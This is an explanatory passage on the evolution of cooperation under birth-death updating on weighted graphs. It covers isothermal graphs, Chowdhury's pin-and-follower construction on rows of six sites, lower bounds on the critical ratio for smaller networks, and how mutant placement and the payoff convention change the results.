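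The proofs covered only regular graphs. Ohtsuki and colleagues had used pair approximation for large regular graphs, and later exact results gave a critical ratio of −(N − 1) for regular graphs of any size, because a cooperator on such a graph helps the same neighbours it competes with. For irregular graphs, Chowdhury cites calculations that found no exception among those with three to eight sites, but all their links had equal weight.

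Exceptions were known only for payoff conventions other than the donation game with averaged payoffs and separate partners. Birth-death updating can favour cooperation if individuals receive part of their own benefit. McAvoy and colleagues also found that it can favour cooperators on a star at intermediate selection intensities, if each cooperator pays a fixed cost and divides one benefit among its neighbours.

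### Graphs where offspring land equally often on every site

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the negative result to isothermal graphs, a large class of weighted graphs in which the link weights at each site add up to the same total. Under neutral drift, offspring land on every site of such a graph equally often. Some sites can still divide that total among many neighbours and others among only one or two.

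A wheel with n sites around the rim is isothermal if each link to the hub has weight 1/n and each link along the rim has weight (n − 1)/(2n). The weights add up to 1 at every site, although the hub has n neighbours and each rim site has three.

On any isothermal graph, two random walkers that start together at a random site take N steps on average to meet again. The first two disagreement times are therefore t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2 whatever the weights, just as on a regular graph. The critical ratio for birth-death updating, t₁/(t₂ − t₁), depends only on these two times, so it also equals the regular-graph value, −(N − 1).

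The weights do affect t₃, which matters under death-birth updating. Allen and colleagues found that, under this updating, an isothermal graph behaves like a regular graph whose number of neighbours is a weighted average of the sites' effective numbers of neighbours. For the wheel, this average approaches 2 as the rim grows. With 1,000 rim sites, the critical ratio is therefore close to 2 under death-birth updating and −1,000 under birth-death updating.

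The cancellation appeared to occur only on isothermal graphs. Allen, Lippner and Nowak left open whether birth-death updating could ever support cooperation on a non-isothermal weighted graph.

### Six sites in a row

In 2026 Chowdhury proved that birth-death updating can support cooperation on any network with at least six sites and a path that visits each site once. For any b/c above 1, some choice of positive link weights makes weak selection favour cooperation. The proof still assumes the donation game, averaged payoffs and symmetric link weights, and the same weights determine both who interacts and where offspring go.

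The benchmark is ρ_C > ρ_D, with both types introduced in the same way, and the neutral benchmark gives the same critical ratio.

The simplest case is the row of six. Number the sites 1 to 6 and give the five links the weights 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100 and 1,000,000. The weights are symmetric, but influence is not, because each parent divides its offspring in proportion to its own links:

| Site | Where its offspring land | Average time between arrivals |
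|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always on site 2 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 99.99% on site 1, 0.01% on site 3 | 3 steps |
| 3 | 1% on site 4, 99% on site 2 | 600 steps |

Sites 4, 5 and 6 mirror these three. Site 3 sends nearly all its offspring to site 2, but site 2 sends almost none back because its link to site 1 is much stronger. Chowdhury calls sites 3 and 4 "pins" and the two sites beyond each one its "followers". Under birth-death updating, a site's reproductive value is inversely proportional to its total link weight, so the two pins together have more than 99.9% of all reproductive value.

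When a cooperator appears at a random site among defectors, it has a 2/3 chance of landing on a follower, where a defector's offspring soon replaces it. It has a 1/3 chance of landing on a pin, where it earns −c because all its partners defect, but is unlikely to be replaced for about 600 steps.

During that time, the pin keeps sending cooperators to its followers. Under drift, the nearer follower's ancestry leads back to the pin after 12 steps on average, and the farther follower's after 18. Both followers therefore usually cooperate long before the pin changes.

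There are now two groups of three, one of cooperators and one of defectors. The cooperators help each other and earn about b − c each, while the defectors earn about 0. Each pin sends 1% of its offspring across the weak link to the other pin, so the pin that reproduces more often is more likely to convert the other. The converted pin's followers then change too, which completes the takeover.

As the weights become more extreme, the cooperative group wins this contest with probability

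h = [1 + δ(b − c)] / [2 + δ(b − c)]

and the fixation probabilities approach ρ_C = h/3 and ρ_D = (1 − h)/3. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, they are about 0.182 and 0.152, compared with 0.167 under drift. For small δ, ρ_C is approximately 1/6 + δ(b − c)/12. B and C are therefore both 1/12 in the limit, and the critical ratio approaches 1.

Cooperation succeeds here because a pin gives almost all its help to a follower that almost never replaces it. The pin competes mainly with the other pin, which receives only 1% of that help. No arrangement of weights on an isothermal graph can separate help from competition in this way.

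The mechanism also explains why a row needs six sites to approach a ratio of 1. A follower must send most of its offspring somewhere other than its pin, so each pin needs at least two followers.

On longer rows, the extra sites join the followers. If the network has other links, giving them small enough weights barely changes the result. A complete graph of six sites has a critical ratio of −5 when all its links have equal weight, but unequal weights can bring the ratio as close to 1 as desired. Two neighbouring pins, each attached to its own connected group of at least two followers, are enough, even if no path runs through every site. No weighting works on a star, however many leaves it has.

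Strong links within groups alone do not produce this effect. Chowdhury divided a complete graph of five nodes into a pair and a group of three, with equal weights within each group and a single weight for all links between them. However strong the internal links were, no benefit was large enough for weak selection to favour cooperation. This was because neither group had a protected site where a new cooperator could establish itself.

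For selection to favour cooperation, groups must also spread faster when their members earn more. *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* models separate subpopulations connected by migration, and selection never favours cooperation in that model. Chowdhury points out that migration there does not depend on a subpopulation's average fitness, whereas a cooperative group in the row of six sends out more offspring because its members earn more.

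### Why the benefit must exceed the cost

No choice of weights helps cooperators if b ≤ c. When a cooperator and a defector are linked, some of the cooperator's interactions are with a defector, and some of the defector's are with a cooperator. The cooperator's advantage in help received is therefore less than b, and it also bears the cost c, so it earns less than the defector at every such link.

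With symmetric weights, this is enough to show that selection opposes cooperation when b ≤ c. The relevant quantity is the total reproductive value of the sites that cooperators occupy. Under neutral drift, the expected gains and losses in this total cancel across every link. When b ≤ c, selection favours the defector on each link between a cooperator and a defector, so the total falls on average at every step. The total starts at the cooperator's fixation probability under neutral drift, so the fixation probability under selection must be lower.

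The argument applies at any selection intensity that keeps fecundities positive. By the same argument, a ratio near 1 requires extreme weights, because the cooperator's advantage in help approaches b only if the two individuals on a contested link rarely interact with each other.

### Smaller networks

With fewer than six sites, groups cannot separate so cleanly. Chowdhury found the lowest critical ratio that weights can approach on each of these networks, with a mutant equally likely to appear at any site:

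| Network | Lower bound on the critical ratio |
|---|---|
| Row of two, three or four | no positive ratio |
| Row of five | 7 |
| Ring of four | 3 |
| Ring of five | 3/2 |
| Row or ring of six or more | 1 |

Every positive ratio lies strictly above its bound.

In the ring of four, two neighbouring pins share the other two sites as followers. When one pin cooperates and the other defects, the boundary between cooperators and defectors moves back and forth along the followers and is equally likely to be next to the cooperating pin, between the followers, or next to the defecting pin. The cooperating pin's follower therefore cooperates two thirds of the time, and the defecting pin's follower one third. The pins' average payoffs are 2b/3 − c and b/3, so the cooperating pin earns more only if b/c > 3.

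The ring of five, which has a third follower, is more favourable to cooperation. If the middle follower sends half its offspring each way, each outer follower receives offspring from its pin twice as often as from the middle follower, so it agrees with its pin five sixths of the time. The difference in help received rises from b/3 to 2b/3, and the threshold falls to 3/2.

The row of five has room for only one protected group, a pin with two followers. The other two sites form a pair whose members constantly replace each other. A cooperator that appears in this pair must first compete with the defector it is helping. The cooperator earns −c and the defector earns b, so a larger benefit puts the cooperator at a greater disadvantage.

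A cooperator that starts at the pin has a first-order effect proportional to b − 3c, and one that starts at either member of the pair has an effect proportional to −2c. The effects for these three starting positions add up to b − 7c, which gives the bound of 7. The two followers contribute nothing in the limit, because mutants that start there disappear.

Chowdhury proved the exact lower bound for 17 of the 21 connected networks with five sites. For the other four, all densely linked, the bound lies between 1 and 3/2, and Chowdhury conjectures that it is 3/2. A computer search from 3,000 starting points found no counterexample. If the conjecture is true, no network with fewer than six sites can approach a ratio of 1.

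### How unequal the weights must be

The bounds are limits, and the weights needed to get near them are extreme. Chowdhury gives these examples, again with mutants at random sites:

| Network | Link weights in order | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Row of six | 1,000, 10, 1, 10, 1,000 | 2.32 |
| Row of six | 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100, 1,000,000 | 1.06 |
| Ring of four | 1, 40, 64,000, 40 | 3.68 |
| Ring of five | 1, 64, 8,388,608, 8,388,608, 64 | 1.60 |
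| Row of five | 6,400, 1, 80, 40,960,000 | 7.80 |

A thousandfold difference between the strongest and weakest links is enough to make the critical ratio fairly low on the row of six, but bringing it close to 1 takes a millionfold difference. Mild inequality may not help at all. On a complete graph of five, for example, no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation if the strongest link is at most 1.75 times as strong as the weakest.

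On some networks, these thresholds also depend on selection being weak. On the row of six, the limiting threshold stays at 1 for any fixed selection intensity that keeps fecundities positive. On the ring of five with equal inner links and linear fecundity, it rises from 3/2 under weak selection to 7/3 when δc is 0.5. Once δc reaches 0.8, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation.

The weights that help cooperation under one update rule can also hurt it under another. Chowdhury's death-birth formula for the ring of four, together with the results for birth-death updating, gives these ratios with averaged payoffs and mutants at random sites:

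| Link weights around the ring | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −3 | infinite |
| 1, 0.1, 1, 0.1 | −3 | 1.49 |
| 1, 40, 64,000, 40 | 3.68 | 1,771 |

The second ring consists of two strongly linked pairs. It is isothermal, so birth-death updating cannot favour cooperation there, while death-birth updating favours it with only a modest benefit. On the third ring, by contrast, selection at b/c = 10 favours cooperation under birth-death updating but opposes it under death-birth updating. Birth-death updating therefore opposes cooperation on isothermal graphs and some others, such as stars, but not on all graphs.

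### Where mutants appear

The ratios on these networks are low only if a mutant has a reasonable chance of starting at a pin. If mutations arise in newborn offspring, that chance is small, because offspring rarely land on pins. On the row of six with million-to-one weights, a third of the sites are pins, but only about one newborn in 300 lands on one.

With this change, the row of five no longer favors cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio. If a mutant is m times as likely to appear in the pair as at the pin, the lowest critical ratio that the weights can approach is 3 + 2m. With random placement, m is 2 and this limit is 7. With the weights in the table, 40% of newborns land in the pair and about one in 31,600 lands on the pin, so a larger benefit does more harm in the pair than good at the pin. Chowdhury proved that no benefit is large enough under any weighting of the row. On networks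 of up to five sites, newborn mutants can gain an advantage only if the network contains a ring of four or five.

The other lower bounds stay the same, but the ratio for any particular weighting can change considerably:

| Network | Strongest link ÷ weakest | Mutants at random sites | Mutants in newborns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of six | 1,000 | 2.32 | 11.5 |
| Row of six | 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
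| Ring of four | 64,000 | 3.68 | 6.28 |
| Ring of five | 8.4 million | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Row of five | 41 million | 7.80 | no positive ratio |

In the row of six, let the outer links have weight Q, the next links q, and the middle link 1. When mutants arise at random sites, the critical ratio approaches 1 if both q and Q/q grow without limit. When mutants arise in newborns, Q must grow faster than q². If q²/Q stays fixed as q grows, followers send enough offspring back to their pins for mutants that start on followers to affect the outcome. The ratio then approaches about 3.1 when q²/Q is 0.1 and about 9.3 when it is 0.25. When q²/Q is 0.5 or more, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation once q is large.

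The neutral fixation probability also changes. For newborn mutants on the million-to-one row of six, it is about 0.0017 instead of the usual 1/N (0.167). Under weak selection, comparing a newborn cooperator's fixation probability with 1/N would therefore make the cooperator appear disfavored even when selection favors it. Maciejewski and colleagues had warned that the usual tests fail on irregular graphs for this reason, and McAvoy and Allen provide a weak-selection formula that works for any distribution of starting sites.

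Selection also changes a newborn cooperator's fixation probability by a much smaller absolute amount. But the change relative to the neutral value approaches δ(b − c)/2 under both ways of introducing mutants as the weights become extreme, with Q growing faster than q².

When payoffs accumulate, selection also affects where new mutants appear. For the ring of four with weights 1, 40, 64,000 and 40, birth-death updating gives:

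| Payoffs | Mutants at random sites | Mutants in newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 3.68 | 6.28 |
| Accumulated | no positive ratio | 1.40 |

In a population of cooperators, the two strongly linked sites now earn about 1,560 times as much as the pins. They produce more of the offspring and send them mostly to each other, so new defectors land on the pins even less often than under drift. This lowers ρ_D enough to create a positive threshold. Holding the newborns' locations at their neutral distribution in Chowdhury's calculation instead makes the benefit coefficient negative, and the threshold disappears. A critical ratio for an irregular graph under birth-death updating therefore has no definite value until the modeller specifies both the payoff convention and how mutants arise.
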